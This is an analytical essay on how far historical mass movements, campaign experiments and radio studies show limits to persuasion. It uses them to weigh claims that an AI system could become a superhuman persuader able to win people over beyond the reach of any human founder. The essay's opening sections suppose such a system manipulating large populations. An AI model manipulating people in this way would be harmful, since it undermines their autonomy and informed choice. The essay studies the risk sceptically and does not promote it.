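# What historical mass movements reveal about the upper limits of persuasive influence

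## The question, and how influence can be measured

Mass movements are religions, political ideologies and organised campaigns that win large numbers of people to a belief and bring them to act on it. They are the largest recorded attempts to change what people think and do. Historians, sociologists, economists and political scientists have long studied why some of them grew and what stopped the others. People who work on artificial intelligence now study them too, to learn what could be accomplished by a superhuman persuader, meaning an AI system that changes people's beliefs or actions more effectively than the best human persuaders do. Whether the great founders and demagogues are a good yardstick for such a system depends on what made their movements large.

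### The ladder from Hubbard to Muhammad

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist doubted that anyone could be better at creating cults than the best cult leaders in history. Nostalgebraist thought an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the science-fiction writer who founded Scientology, but saw no good reason to expect a "super-cult" that would draw in even people who normally want nothing to do with cults. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disagreed on two counts. A reader quoted their exchange in the comments after Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) took up the same dispute in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*.

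Alexander began by arguing that the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks manipulation can't exceed the level of the best manipulator so far. Socrates might have supposed that nothing gets colder than about 40°F, since Athens seldom does. Absolute zero is far colder, and physicists needed careful experiments and a theory to determine it. Alexander thought a claimed limit on manipulation needed comparable support. The best manipulator so far might be exactly at the limit, Alexander allowed, but he had seen no evidence for it.

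Alexander also argued that influence can exceed Hubbard's, and that Hubbard may only mark the point at which people stop using the word "cult". He placed Hitler one level higher. Hitler joined a party of fifty-five members, became dictator in about ten years (closer to fourteen, from 1919 to 1933), and reportedly won over people who had come to a speech hating him. Alexander placed Muhammad above Hitler. Muhammad was a merchant who started with family and friends and died as ruler of Arabia, and by Alexander's figure a fifth of humanity still reveres him. Alexander concluded, "The level above Mohammed is the one we should be worried about."

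Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reached a similar view without drawing on history. The argument imagines a system that imitates the best human persuaders and can also read every signal a listener gives off, think for as long as it needs, draw on a vast store of knowledge, rehearse the conversation against simulated people, and avoid every stupid or emotional move. Mowshowitz thinks such a system would obviously be far more persuasive than any human, and that the only open question is how early in the development of AI it will arrive. A more modest version of the argument requires no new skill. Each gifted persuader succeeds with some people and fails with others, so a system that could imitate whichever persuader suits the listener would outdo all of them.

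These are decent arguments that the best humans are not at the ceiling in conversation. The ladder is supposed to establish something larger, and it rests on a premise that Alexander left unstated: that the size of a movement measures the persuasive skill of its founder. Take the middle rung. The Nazi party won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928 and 37.3% in July 1932, with the same speaker at its head. In between, the German economy collapsed, the party built up its organisation, and Prussia, the largest German state, lifted its ban on Hitler's public speeches. Muhammad, in Alexander's own telling, began with relatives and friends and came back to his native city at the head of an army. Several things other than eloquence could account for careers like these:

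- exposure, meaning how many people actually received the message, as distinct from its being available to them;
- predisposition, or what they already believed or wanted before it arrived;
- personal ties of kinship, friendship or regular acquaintance between members and recruits;
- timing;
- organisation;
- force.

Alexander anticipated the objection from predisposition. He replies that racism and discontent have existed everywhere and always, yet there has been only one Hitler. But a rare result does not require a rare cause. Suppose that a movement on that scale needs five independent conditions, each present in one country out of ten. All five will then coincide in one case out of 100,000, and whoever happens to be leading the movement will look unique in history. Founders may well need great skill too, but we cannot tell from the ladder how much of each rung's height is due to it.

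### Reach, depth and what only looks like persuasion

Nostalgebraist and Alexander disagreed partly because they had different measures of influence in mind. Nostalgebraist's super-cult stands out because it attracts people who are strongly disinclined to join. Alexander ranked leaders mostly by how many followers they had and how much territory they ruled. A movement can grow enormous by finding more willing people, without persuading anyone who was unwilling. The stories of Hitler's converted enemies do bear on Nostalgebraist's doubt, but they are anecdotes, and the measured effect of his speeches is a separate matter.

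Reach and depth are best measured separately. Reach is the number of people whose beliefs or actions a persuader changes. Depth is how large, demanding and lasting the change is in each person, from a shifted survey answer to a life given to a cause. A television advertisement may have great reach but hardly any depth, while a commune whose forty members have signed over their savings has great depth but little reach. The idea of a persuader above Muhammad's level alarms people because it suggests great reach and depth together, but evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. For example, a system that slightly shifts ten million people's views on a tax question may be unable to persuade ten thousand of them to leave their families.

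Headcounts also include many people whom nobody persuaded. Most of the fifth of humanity in Alexander's figure were born to Muslim parents and learned the faith at home. The figure reflects how religions last across generations, but it is weak evidence of the founder's power to persuade a sceptical adult. Conquest can also raise the count without converting anyone.

Outward conformity is harder to subtract. Alexander cited an estimate that 90% of Germans approved of Hitler even late in the war. Some surely did, but people under a government that imprisons critics have reason for preference falsification, which means misstating their views in public because of social or political pressure. An approval figure gathered under those conditions can include both sincere supporters and people who were afraid to answer otherwise, and nobody can tell from the total how many there were of each.

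Persuasion and coercion differ in their means. A threat or a bribe changes the consequences of an act and can leave every belief about its merits unchanged. A lie works by changing what the victim believes, so deception counts as persuasion, however ugly. Real movements use all of these together. Someone who joins a party because the neighbours did, and because the local official has started keeping lists, has been both persuaded and pressured, and might not be able to tell how much each contributed.

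### Receiving, accepting, acting, staying

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller split opinion change into two steps. A person must first receive a message, which takes exposure and some attention, and then accept it. The chance that the message changes someone's mind is the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received.

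Zaller concluded from this that a message can change the most minds among people who pay moderate attention to politics. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but accept fewer, because they hold firmer views and recognise what conflicts with them. Inattentive people are often the easiest to convince but the hardest to reach. To take invented numbers, suppose inattentive people have a 10% chance of receiving a message and a 60% chance of accepting it if they do, so it persuades 6% of them. If the chances are 90% and 10% for close followers, it persuades 9% of them. If they are 50% and 40% for people in between, it persuades 20%.

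Laboratory studies of persuasion mostly ignore whether a message would get people's attention, since they pay participants to sit through it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticized earlier research on AI for this. In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants in total, they found that the chatbots of early 2025 were about as persuasive as human-made campaign videos once people were exposed to either. They then added the real-world cost of getting people's attention. In their simulation, persuading a voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. But campaigns could scale up the ordinary methods much more easily, because nobody had a good way to get millions of voters to talk politics with a chatbot.

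For a movement, acceptance is only the middle of the story. People who agree must also do something about it, and keep doing it. Zaller's two steps therefore extend to a longer chain:

$$\text{lasting followers} = N \times e \times a \times b \times s$$

Here *N* is the population, *e* the share exposed, *a* the share of those exposed who accept, *b* the share of accepters who act, and *s* the share of those who act who stay. The last factor can be small even for mild changes of opinion. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot moved attitudes to immigration by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, but five weeks later the effect was 0.206 points. The effect of a video of a teacher making the same case fell from 0.349 to 0.196 points. Both lost a little over two-fifths of their effect, even without organised opposition.

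Because the factors multiply, influence is zero if any one of them is zero. Improving a single factor, however, may not help much. Suppose a preacher lives in a city of a million people. One per cent of the city hears the preacher, 20% of the hearers are convinced, half of those join, and 40% of the joiners are still members five years later, which makes 400 people. A preacher who convinced every hearer would raise membership fivefold to 2,000, but that is only one resident in five hundred. Even if every hearer also joined and stayed for good, the total would be 10,000, because the other 99% of the city never heard the preacher. Exposure is the binding limit here, meaning the factor that holds influence down at a given time, so that improving the others adds little. If the whole city heard the original preacher, membership would reach 40,000. Acceptance would then be the factor with the most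 room to improve.

This calculation overstates how well the mediocre preacher would do, though. The 1% who turned up were probably the curious and the lonely, and the other 99% would be a tougher audience, so acceptance would fall as exposure rose. On the other side, the best argument for Alexander's ladder is that converts can recruit others. If each of them does, the chain runs again every year with more preachers, and a small advantage in acceptance compounds. A group that grows by 4% a year is about seven times its original size after fifty years, and one that grows by 6% is about eighteen times. Skill could matter a great deal in this way, provided that the founder's advantage passes to later recruiters and nothing else stops the growth first.

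### The persuasion rate

Comparing the influence of a radio station, a leaflet and a chatbot requires a common unit. The usual one is the persuasion rate, which the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in a 2007 study of Fox News, the conservative American cable channel. It is the share of people whose behaviour a message changed, among those who were exposed to it and would not have behaved that way anyway.

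Its derivation is short. Call the persuasion rate *f*, and let *y*₀ be the share of people who would do the thing (vote for a party, say) without any message. If a share *e* of a group hears the message, then the share who end up doing it is *y* = *y*₀ + *e* × *f* × (1 − *y*₀). Write this once for a treated group T, which the message could easily reach, and once for a control group C, which it mostly could not. Subtract one from the other and rearrange:

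$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Suppose that 40% of people in the treated towns and 10% in the control towns heard a broadcast, and that 33% and 30% respectively voted for the party it favoured. Dividing the 3-point difference in voting by the 30-point difference in exposure gives 0.10, and dividing that by the 70% who were not already voting for the party gives about 14%. (This uses the control group's 30% for *y*₀, which is slightly too high because a tenth of that group also heard the broadcast. Correcting for this changes the answer from 14.3% to 14.1%.) For every hundred residents, 30 extra people heard the broadcast, of whom 21 were not already voting for the party and 3 were persuaded to.

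A persuasion rate of 14% and a shift of 3 points in the vote thus describe the same event. Keeping both measures in mind would help in most disputes over whether propaganda "works". It also helps in applying laboratory results to real campaigns. Chen and colleagues found that the chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support for one immigration policy by about 13 percentage points when everyone in the treated groups was exposed. A campaign that exposed an extra tenth of the electorate to something equally effective would raise total support by 1.3 points.

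A persuasion rate is only as accurate as its measure of exposure. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they counted viewers. The rate is also net, so a broadcast that wins over five people and repels two counts as persuading three. It doesn't measure the depth of a change either, so a vote that took ten minutes and a decision to enter a monastery would each count as one changed behaviour.

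Mass movements are also hard to study with control groups because converts talk to the people in them. The more a message spreads by word of mouth, the smaller the difference between towns that received it directly and towns that did not, and the weaker its effect appears. The largest movements have no control group at all, since nobody can compare seventh-century Arabia with an Arabia that had no Muhammad. The best numbers therefore come from natural experiments, which use an accident of history or geography, such as where a radio signal reached, in place of random assignment. Such accidents are much more common for broadcasts and elections than for conversions that change a person's whole life, so researchers have measured shallow influence fairly well but deep influence rather poorly.

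### The movements that left no record

In the first century a man named Theudas led a crowd to the river Jordan and promised that the water would part for them. The Roman governor sent cavalry, who killed many of the followers and brought Theudas's head back to Jerusalem. The historian Josephus described the affair in a few lines, and the Acts of the Apostles mentions someone of that name with about four hundred followers. Nobody knows how well Theudas spoke. He may have been one of the most compelling people of the century, but the cavalry would have ended his movement anyway.

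The main weakness of the historical evidence on persuasion is that people write histories of movements that succeeded. Theudas got a few lines, but thousands of other prophets, agitators and pamphleteers got none. Biographies of great founders describe nearly all of them as magnetic. To test whether magnetism builds movements, one would also need to know how common it was among founders who failed, and the people around them mostly did not record it.

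Chance alone can make a leader look like a genius. If 1,024 founders of equal ability each start with fifty followers, and every year each group either doubles or collapses on a coin toss, one group should be left after ten years. It will have 51,200 members, and its leader will have succeeded ten years in a row. Real movements don't grow or collapse by coin toss, but anyone who infers a leader's skill from the size of a surviving movement has to show how far the real process differs from this one.

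Testimony about the founder's gifts does not settle the question either, because an awestruck account of a speech shows only that the speech impressed someone. Alexander relied on reports from early Nazis that everyone who talked to Hitler, then a new recruit, started to agree with him. Witnesses who joined, or who recalled the scene after 1933, are also a selected group. People judge persuasiveness poorly even in controlled conditions. Chen and colleagues point to research in which the perceived effectiveness of a message rarely correlated with its actual effect on attitudes, and they fault OpenAI for rating a model's persuasive power largely on such impressions.

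The lack of records of failed movements also limits what the largest observed movement can prove. If historians knew that a hundred thousand capable founders had tried, under all sorts of conditions, and that all of them had stalled at about the same size, that would hint at a ceiling, at least for human founders with human means. Without a count of the attempts, the largest movement so far doesn't establish a limit, and Alexander was right about that. But the missing records aren't evidence that a larger movement is possible either, and still less that better persuasion could produce one. The thermometer in the Athenian example measured only temperature, whereas a movement's size is the product of several factors, so size alone can't reveal a limit on persuasion the way temperature readings revealed absolute zero.

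Studies can avoid this problem by fixing the list of people or places before the outcome is known. A researcher can examine what happened in every town within range of a transmitter, or in every district a speaker visited and those he skipped.

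## How much the message and the speaker matter

Researchers have tested Hitler's influence as a speaker more thoroughly than anyone else's. Bavaria thought his oratory dangerous enough to ban him from speaking in public in March 1925, and Prussia, Saxony and other German states followed. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, and he made 455 public appearances between then and the election of March 1933. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, put his total audience at 4.5 million or more, counting people once for every speech they attended. They used police head counts where available and otherwise scaled down press figures, because Nazi newspapers inflated the crowds. His party won 44% of the vote in the March 1933 election.

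Hitler used loudspeakers and later an aircraft, and he campaigned far more extensively than any rival. His speeches should therefore have swung the mass electorate if any speeches could.

### Visited and unvisited counties

Hitler's party chose his stops deliberately, so simply comparing the places he visited with those he skipped would mislead. He tended to go to counties with many voters, places where he had spoken before, places where his propaganda chief Joseph Goebbels also spoke and, once he began to campaign by plane in April 1932, places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert used these and other facts, including the party's previous vote and local membership, to estimate how likely each of about a thousand counties was to get a visit. They then paired visited counties with unvisited ones that had been almost equally likely to get one.

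The study counted a county as visited if its main town was within ten kilometres of a speech. Counties whose main town was ten to twenty kilometres away could not serve as comparisons, since their residents might have gone to listen. The study then compared how much the Nazi vote changed between elections in visited and comparison counties. If the vote would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the visits, any difference is the effect of the visit.

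The table gives the results from Selb and Munzert's appendix, in percentage points of all eligible voters. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Election | Change in similar unvisited counties | Extra change in visited counties | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | +12.7 | +0.4 | −2.0 to +2.8 |
| April 1932 (presidential runoff) | +4.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 to +2.2 |
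| July 1932 | +19.3 | −2.3 | −4.1 to −0.5 |
| November 1932 | −4.9 | +0.2 | −0.6 to +1.0 |
| March 1933 | +11.1 | +0.5 | −0.9 to +1.9 |

In comparable counties that Hitler did not visit between the elections, the Nazi vote rose by 12.7 points in 1930 and by another 19.3 points in July 1932. His visits added almost nothing to these gains. Counties he visited three or more times did no better than counties he visited once, and crowds of over 20,000 did no more for the party than crowds of under 5,000.

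The only gain came in the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Hindenburg, who did not campaign himself, had used an emergency decree to cut the campaign to six days. Hitler hired a plane and spoke 21 times across the country, up to five times a day. Selb and Munzert suggest that the effect appeared because the campaign was too short and one-sided for opposing messages to erode it. They may be right, but the estimate rests on only 52 counties, and the July result is another reason for caution. It is statistically at least as strong as the runoff result, but it links Hitler's visits to a lower Nazi vote, in the election where the party's vote rose most. Either the visits lost his party votes that summer, which is hard to believe, or the matching left some difference between the two groups of counties, which could also have happened in April.

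Before the election of May 1928, an average of about 1,900 people came to hear Hitler speak. Between September 1930 and July 1932, the average was about 18,500. He may have improved as a speaker, and loudspeakers let him fill larger venues, but a tenfold increase suggests that people came largely because his party had already become important.

### What the comparison cannot rule out

These results are consistent with Hitler's speeches having persuaded some of his listeners. If a tenth of a county's voters went to hear him, half of them already supported him, and he won over one in seven of the rest, his share of the county's vote would rise by 0.7 percentage points. That is within the margin of error for every election in the table except July 1932. So the stories of sceptics who came away converted could be true, and fairly common, without being visible in the returns.

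A second gap is more serious. If newspapers carried a speech in Munich to readers everywhere, it could raise the vote equally in visited and unvisited counties, and comparing them would show no effect. Selb and Munzert think newspapers had little such influence, because most of the public media were hostile to Hitler, his party's own national paper sold few copies, and the German press was regional. But people also spread news by word of mouth, and by July 1932 about 86% of counties lay within 50 kilometres of a speech. The finer data for 1930, which cover 3,864 municipalities, hint at a local effect. The estimate was +2.4 points within five kilometres of a speech and +1.0 within ten, and the effect disappeared at greater distances. The first estimate is only weakly significant, and the second is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

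The number of listeners puts some limit on how many votes speeches could have won directly. Between the elections of September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote grew by about 7.4 million. Estimated audiences over that period totaled 3.2 million, including people who came twice, people too young to vote and people who were already Nazis. Even if every listener had been a new convert, they would account for less than half of the growth.

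Speeches could still have worked through the party's activists, who would have voted for Hitler anyway but may have canvassed their neighbours more energetically after hearing him. Rallies also raised money and recruited members. Selb and Munzert's sample of membership cards was too small to detect a burst of joining just after a speech, but over longer periods they found no systematic difference in local party growth between visited and unvisited counties. Some effects of a visit may not have been persuasion. In 1930 turnout fell by 2.4 percentage points in visited counties relative to matched unvisited ones, apparently at the Communists' expense, and Selb and Munzert suspect that violence around Nazi events kept opponents at home.

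The study's largest omission is Hitler's effect as party leader. It compares counties where he spoke with counties where he didn't, but he led the party in all of them. The comparison therefore can't measure the effect of having him as leader, of his decision to seek power through elections, or of his hold over the party's factions. His strategic judgement could have been decisive even if his speaking tours were not.

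### From Erie County to the doorstep

Researchers had been surprised by small campaign effects before. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee, had watched what Hitler seemed to achieve with propaganda and wanted to know whether a campaign could manipulate Americans too. In 1940 he, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed a panel of about 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, every month in the run-up to the presidential election. *The People's Choice* (1944) reported that only about 8% switched parties between May and October. For about half the panel, the campaign merely reinforced a choice they had made by May. Another 14% went from undecided to the side that their religion, class and place of residence would have predicted. As Selb and Munzert put it, the campaign had activated predispositions. However, an American presidential race is a poor place to look for large effects, because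 two well-funded campaigns push in opposite directions and may cancel each other out.

The US Army had no such problem with its own soldiers. During the Second World War it made recruits watch *Why We Fight*, a film series by the Hollywood director Frank Capra. A team led by the psychologist Carl Hovland tested the films by showing them to some units and not others, then giving both groups questionnaires that did not mention them. Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). The films taught facts very well. After *The Battle of Britain*, 78% of the soldiers knew how the Royal Air Force had protected its planes on the ground, against 21% of those who had not seen it. Opinions on matters that the film covered directly also changed, though usually by less. But the film had almost no effect on the soldiers' willingness to fight,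 which it was made to increase. Low exposure and opposing arguments cannot explain this failure, because nearly all the soldiers in the units shown the film saw it and nobody argued against it. One explanation is that the soldiers had been hearing the case for the war since Pearl Harbor, and it had already motivated those it could.

Modern studies of this kind use random assignment and real votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in American campaigns, and added nine studies of their own. The campaigns contacted some voters and left similar ones alone. An opponent's advertising reached both groups, so it could not cancel the effect. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that contact in the last two months of a general election changes the choice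 of about one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they thought the earlier experiments could support was one in 175.

Kalla and Broockman's most useful comparison is between two campaigns by the same persuader, their partner Working America, a national canvassing organisation. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, it raised support for its candidate by about 11 points among the people it spoke to. In the 2016 general election, with the same staff writing the scripts, its conversations had an average effect of about zero in the experiments that measured opinion during the last two months. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that all the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters have little to go on and a good argument can persuade them. In a general election, most people decide by party label, and by the autumn they have already heard whatever else they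 care to know. Canvassing in Ohio that August did raise support for the Democratic candidate for the Senate, but the gain had vanished by election day. On ballot measures, which carry no party label, campaign contact moved votes by about 3 points on average.

Skill may still matter in two exceptional cases. Campaigns appeared to succeed when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and they worked hard to find the voters who would object to it. Working America also ran early experiments to learn which kinds of voter were responding, then concentrated on those. Kalla and Broockman estimate that this brought in 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than choosing targets by polls, experience and intuition would have. They warn that such exceptions could be flukes, but if they are real, choosing whom to talk to did more than improving what was said.

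Some messages are still more persuasive than others. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The advertisements differed in persuasive effect by small but meaningful amounts, and common theories of what makes an advertisement work did little to predict which would do best. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing gives an advantage to campaigns that can afford to show the winning advertisement widely. Professional persuaders thus seem unable to reliably identify their own best work, so a system that could do this might persuade more people than they do. The gain would be small where the messages differ little in effect, at least among messages that humans have thought of.

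Kalla and Broockman's evidence concerns one more letter or conversation on behalf of a candidate whom voters mostly know about already. They say it does not cover a candidate's qualities, positions or overall message, so it doesn't show what would happen if the candidates themselves were different.

### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

To learn how much a message's quality affects its success, we would ideally run history several times with the same messages and see whether the same ones succeed. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, the Music Lab, drew 14,341 participants, mostly from a site popular with teenagers. Each participant saw a list of 48 songs by unknown bands and could listen to, rate and download any of them.

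The website randomly assigned participants either to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs, or to a second condition, where they also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. It split the second group into eight "worlds" and showed people download counts only from their own world. The worlds were therefore eight separate histories with the same songs, interchangeable populations and download counts that all started at zero.

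Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent condition, where listeners couldn't see how often others had downloaded each song. They ran the experiment twice. The first time, listeners who could see the download counts saw the songs in a grid in random order. The second time, the website listed the songs for them from most to least downloaded, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

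In both experiments, seeing other people's choices made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds. It also made the hits harder to predict. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. Good songs did better on average, and the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. A song that gained a few early downloads by luck attracted more listeners, some of whom also downloaded it. Someone who saw only one world would have found a clear winner and could easily have credited its success to its quality.

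*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but some of the best songs regained their popularity. People also downloaded fewer songs overall than when the counts were accurate, so the false counts redistributed success among the songs without increasing total downloads, and may have reduced them.

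Downloading a song in the experiment was very different from joining a sect, because it was free, no rival band tried to stop it, and the participants could not talk to one another. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which would make success there even less predictable. High stakes might have the opposite effect, since people presumably examine a creed that will lose them their friends more carefully than they examine a song. The measure of quality also reflects what these particular teenagers already liked as well as the songs' craft, so a brilliant song in a style they hated would have scored badly.

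### Atatürk's visits

The best evidence that a leader's presence can change people comes from Turkey. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the general who founded the Turkish Republic in 1923, toured the country until his death in 1938 to promote a new national identity. This included "Pure Turkish", a version of the language that replaced Arabic and Persian words with Turkish ones, some newly invented. Turkish first names are often ordinary words, so parents could adopt the new vocabulary when they named a child. *Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building* (Assouad, 2021) classified the names of about 15 million people born between 1920 and 1950. Atatürk visited 154 of the country's 973 districts, and the study compared names in those districts before and after his first visit with names in districts he had not visited.

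A visit from Atatürk raised the share of newborns with Pure Turkish names by 0.45 percentage points, or 7% of its earlier level. He might have picked places that were about to change anyway, so Assouad repeated the analysis using only districts along his route, not his destinations. The effect there was slightly larger, at 0.56 points. Little changed in the first five years after a visit, but the effect reached about 1.5 points after fifteen years and was gone after twenty-five.

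A speech should have its greatest effect soon after people hear it, so the delay suggests that something else caused much of the change. Assouad points to the People's Houses, local cultural centres that the ruling party opened from 1932. They were more likely to open near places Atatürk had visited, on average about ten years after the visit. The houses also raised the share of Pure Turkish names, but only in districts where he had been. Most of the effect along his route came from visits where he met local notables, and it was weak where he met only the crowd. It was also concentrated in more literate districts. Atatürk seems to have won over officials and educated families, who then took up the new identity and may have helped to build the institutions that spread it.

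Some of these details are less certain than the main result. In the full set of districts, the difference between meeting notables and meeting crowds is unclear. *Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building* (Assouad 2020), an earlier draft, reported that places with an old nationalist club did not drive the effect, but the 2021 version finds a stronger effect in those places. The draft also concluded that Atatürk was more effective than his prime minister, İsmet İnönü, whom people considered less charismatic. In the later version, Atatürk's estimated effect is still larger, but the difference could easily be chance. If a less charismatic politician on a similar tour did nearly as well, the visit itself may have mattered more than the speaker's charisma. Some of the new names may also reflect preference falsification by parents who wanted to please an official.

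The Turkish and German results are compatible. An effect of 0.45 points is about the size of the standard error in Selb and Munzert's most precise estimate, so they could not have detected it. They also looked for changes at the next election, but Atatürk's visits took longer to have much effect than the whole period between the German elections of 1928 and 1933. Atatürk governed the country he toured, so he could leave behind a publicly funded branch of the only party, whereas Hitler before 1933 left behind a local party that had to compete with all the others. Assouad estimates that even with those advantages, the visits account for only 7% of the total change in names.

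### Winning an opening

Skill could still decide a great deal when several movements compete for the same people. Suppose ten nationalist parties all appeal to the same third of the electorate, and one has a slightly better speaker and so draws slightly larger crowds. Newcomers see the crowds and join that party, donors and ambitious politicians follow, and before long it has nearly the whole third while its rivals have almost nothing. A small advantage in skill, or some early luck, has determined which party wins but has hardly changed how many people could be won over.

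German election results fit this picture fairly well. The Nazis gained almost 35 points between May 1928 and July 1932. Over the same period, the combined share of the Social Democrats and Communists fell only from about 40% to 36%, and the two Catholic parties held steady at around 15 or 16%. All the other parties together, mostly middle-class, conservative and regional ones, fell from about 42% to 11%. These net figures hide some switching in both directions, and the Nazis also gained from higher turnout. But most of their growth seems to have come from voters whose old parties were failing them in the Depression, and the most intense speaking campaign in German history made little headway against the Catholic and socialist blocs.

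This also bears on Alexander's point that there has been only one Hitler. When followers attract more followers, this kind of opening tends to produce one big winner, however many capable people compete for it. Hitler may still have been exceptional, and a better orator leading a rival nationalist party might have kept him obscure. It is much harder to find evidence that a better orator than Hitler, leading the same party in the same years, would have won over the Catholics.

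## Broadcasting, and what listeners already believed

A speaker in a hall mostly reaches people who chose to come. Radio also reached people who had switched on for the music or the weather, including many who would never have gone to a rally. If low exposure had limited persuaders' influence, broadcasting should have increased it, and places with good reception should have changed more than those without.

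### A hill in the way

A radio signal weakens with distance from the transmitter, and hills in between weaken it further. Two villages at the same altitude and the same distance from a station may get very different reception because a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. Engineers predict reception with the Irregular Terrain Model, which combines a transmitter's position, height and power with a map of the terrain. Economists use the model to find natural experiments. They hold distance and altitude constant and compare places that differ mainly in the terrain between them and the transmitter.

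The comparison gives the full effect of a broadcast only if several things are true:

- People with a better signal actually listen more.
- Once the researcher has allowed for distance, city size and the like, places with good and bad reception don't differ in anything else that affects the outcome. Broadcasters put transmitters near big cities, which often vote differently anyway.
- The signal matters because of the programmes under study, and not because the same villages also receive some other station.
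- What listeners hear stays mostly in their own village, since word of mouth would hide part of the effect.

Researchers can partly test the second condition by checking whether the signal "predicts" elections held before the political broadcasts began. It shouldn't.

### German radio changes sides

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared radio reception and votes in about 950 districts. Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to create enough variation in reception, so they also relied on distance from transmitters, and controlled for distance from the nearest city of at least 50,000 people. This design is weaker, but the political content of German broadcasts changed twice, which compensated for the weakness.

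From 1926 to 1928 German radio stations carried no party politics. In 1929 the Nazis and other nationalists organised a referendum against Germany's reparations under the Treaty of Versailles, and the government responded by broadcasting political news and speeches in its own favour. It gave the Nazis and Communists no airtime in the 1930 campaign. Nazi politicians spoke on the radio only four times between 1923 and 29 January 1933. Hitler became chancellor the next day. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March, Nazi officials gave 28 radio speeches, 16 of them by Hitler, and their coalition partner was the only other party that could get on the air.

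Between 1928 and September 1930, the Nazi vote rose less in districts with better radio reception. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%. In March 1933, the party instead gained more where reception was better. They estimate that it would have won 41.0% without radio instead of 43.9%, a difference of 2.9 points, or about a quarter of its gain since November 1932. Hitler's rallies had no measurable effect in the same election.

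Both figures are rough. The standard errors give 95% ranges of about 1.5 to 6.7 points for 1930 and just below zero to 6 points for 1933. Both figures also extrapolate to a Germany with no radio listeners, although every district had some.

The reversal between 1930 and 1933 is the best evidence in the study. Places with good reception were richer and more urban, and the controls may have missed some of that difference. But a hidden difference that made those places resist the Nazis in 1930 should have done the same in 1933. New transmitters can't explain the reversal, because it also appears when the study uses 1928 signal strength for both elections. And in May 1928, while radio was still apolitical, reception had no significant relationship with the Nazi vote. A remaining rival explanation is that districts where the party had been slow to grow had more room to catch up once Hitler was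 in office, though the measured characteristics that went with good reception did not predict larger Nazi gains in 1933.

If the estimate is taken at face value, the government's broadcasts cut the Nazis' gains between 1928 and 1930 by about a fifth. That is a substantial effect, but the government had radio almost to itself for more than three years, and the Nazis still became the country's largest party in that time.

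Adena and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, assuming that four voters listened to each registered set. The rate was 36.8% for the government's message against extremists in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis' appeal for votes in 1933. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. It is also easier to put people off a party than to win them over to one, because people who are put off can vote for anyone else or stay at home. The Nazi broadcasts had more effect in districts with many self-employed people and farm workers, who were already turning to the party in large numbers.

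Radio had no detectable effect on how many people joined the Nazi party in 1932. In early 1933, however, more people joined where reception was better, and the estimates imply that 58% of the new members would not have joined without radio. This effect is far larger than radio's effect on votes, and persuasion may account for only part of it. Many Germans joined that spring to protect or advance their careers. Hearing on the radio that the party now ran the state gave them a reason to join, whatever they thought of its ideas.

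### Medieval pogroms and Nazi broadcasts

Elections under the dictatorship no longer measured opinion, so Adena and colleagues used other evidence of what ordinary Germans were willing to do. They counted the Jews deported from each city before 1942, when deportations still depended largely on denunciations by local people. They also counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* from 1935 to 1938, and attacks on synagogues in the pogrom of November 1938. Cities with a radio signal one standard deviation stronger had 21% more deportations and 22% more letters. Signal strength had no clear effect on the attacks, which party officials had organised.

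These averages combine cities where the broadcasts had opposite effects. To measure attitudes that Nazi radio could not have influenced, the study went back to the Black Death of 1348–50, when people in many German towns murdered their Jewish neighbours, whom they blamed for the plague. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth had already found that these towns were more antisemitic than others in the 1920s and 1930s as well. About 300 cities in the data had a Jewish community at the time of the plague. In those without a pogrom, a signal one standard deviation stronger reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%. In those with a pogrom, the coefficients imply that it increased both by roughly 15%. (The working paper describes the effect in pogrom cities as 2.6 to 3.8 times the average, but it gets these ratios from the gap between the two groups of cities instead of the effect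 in one of them.)

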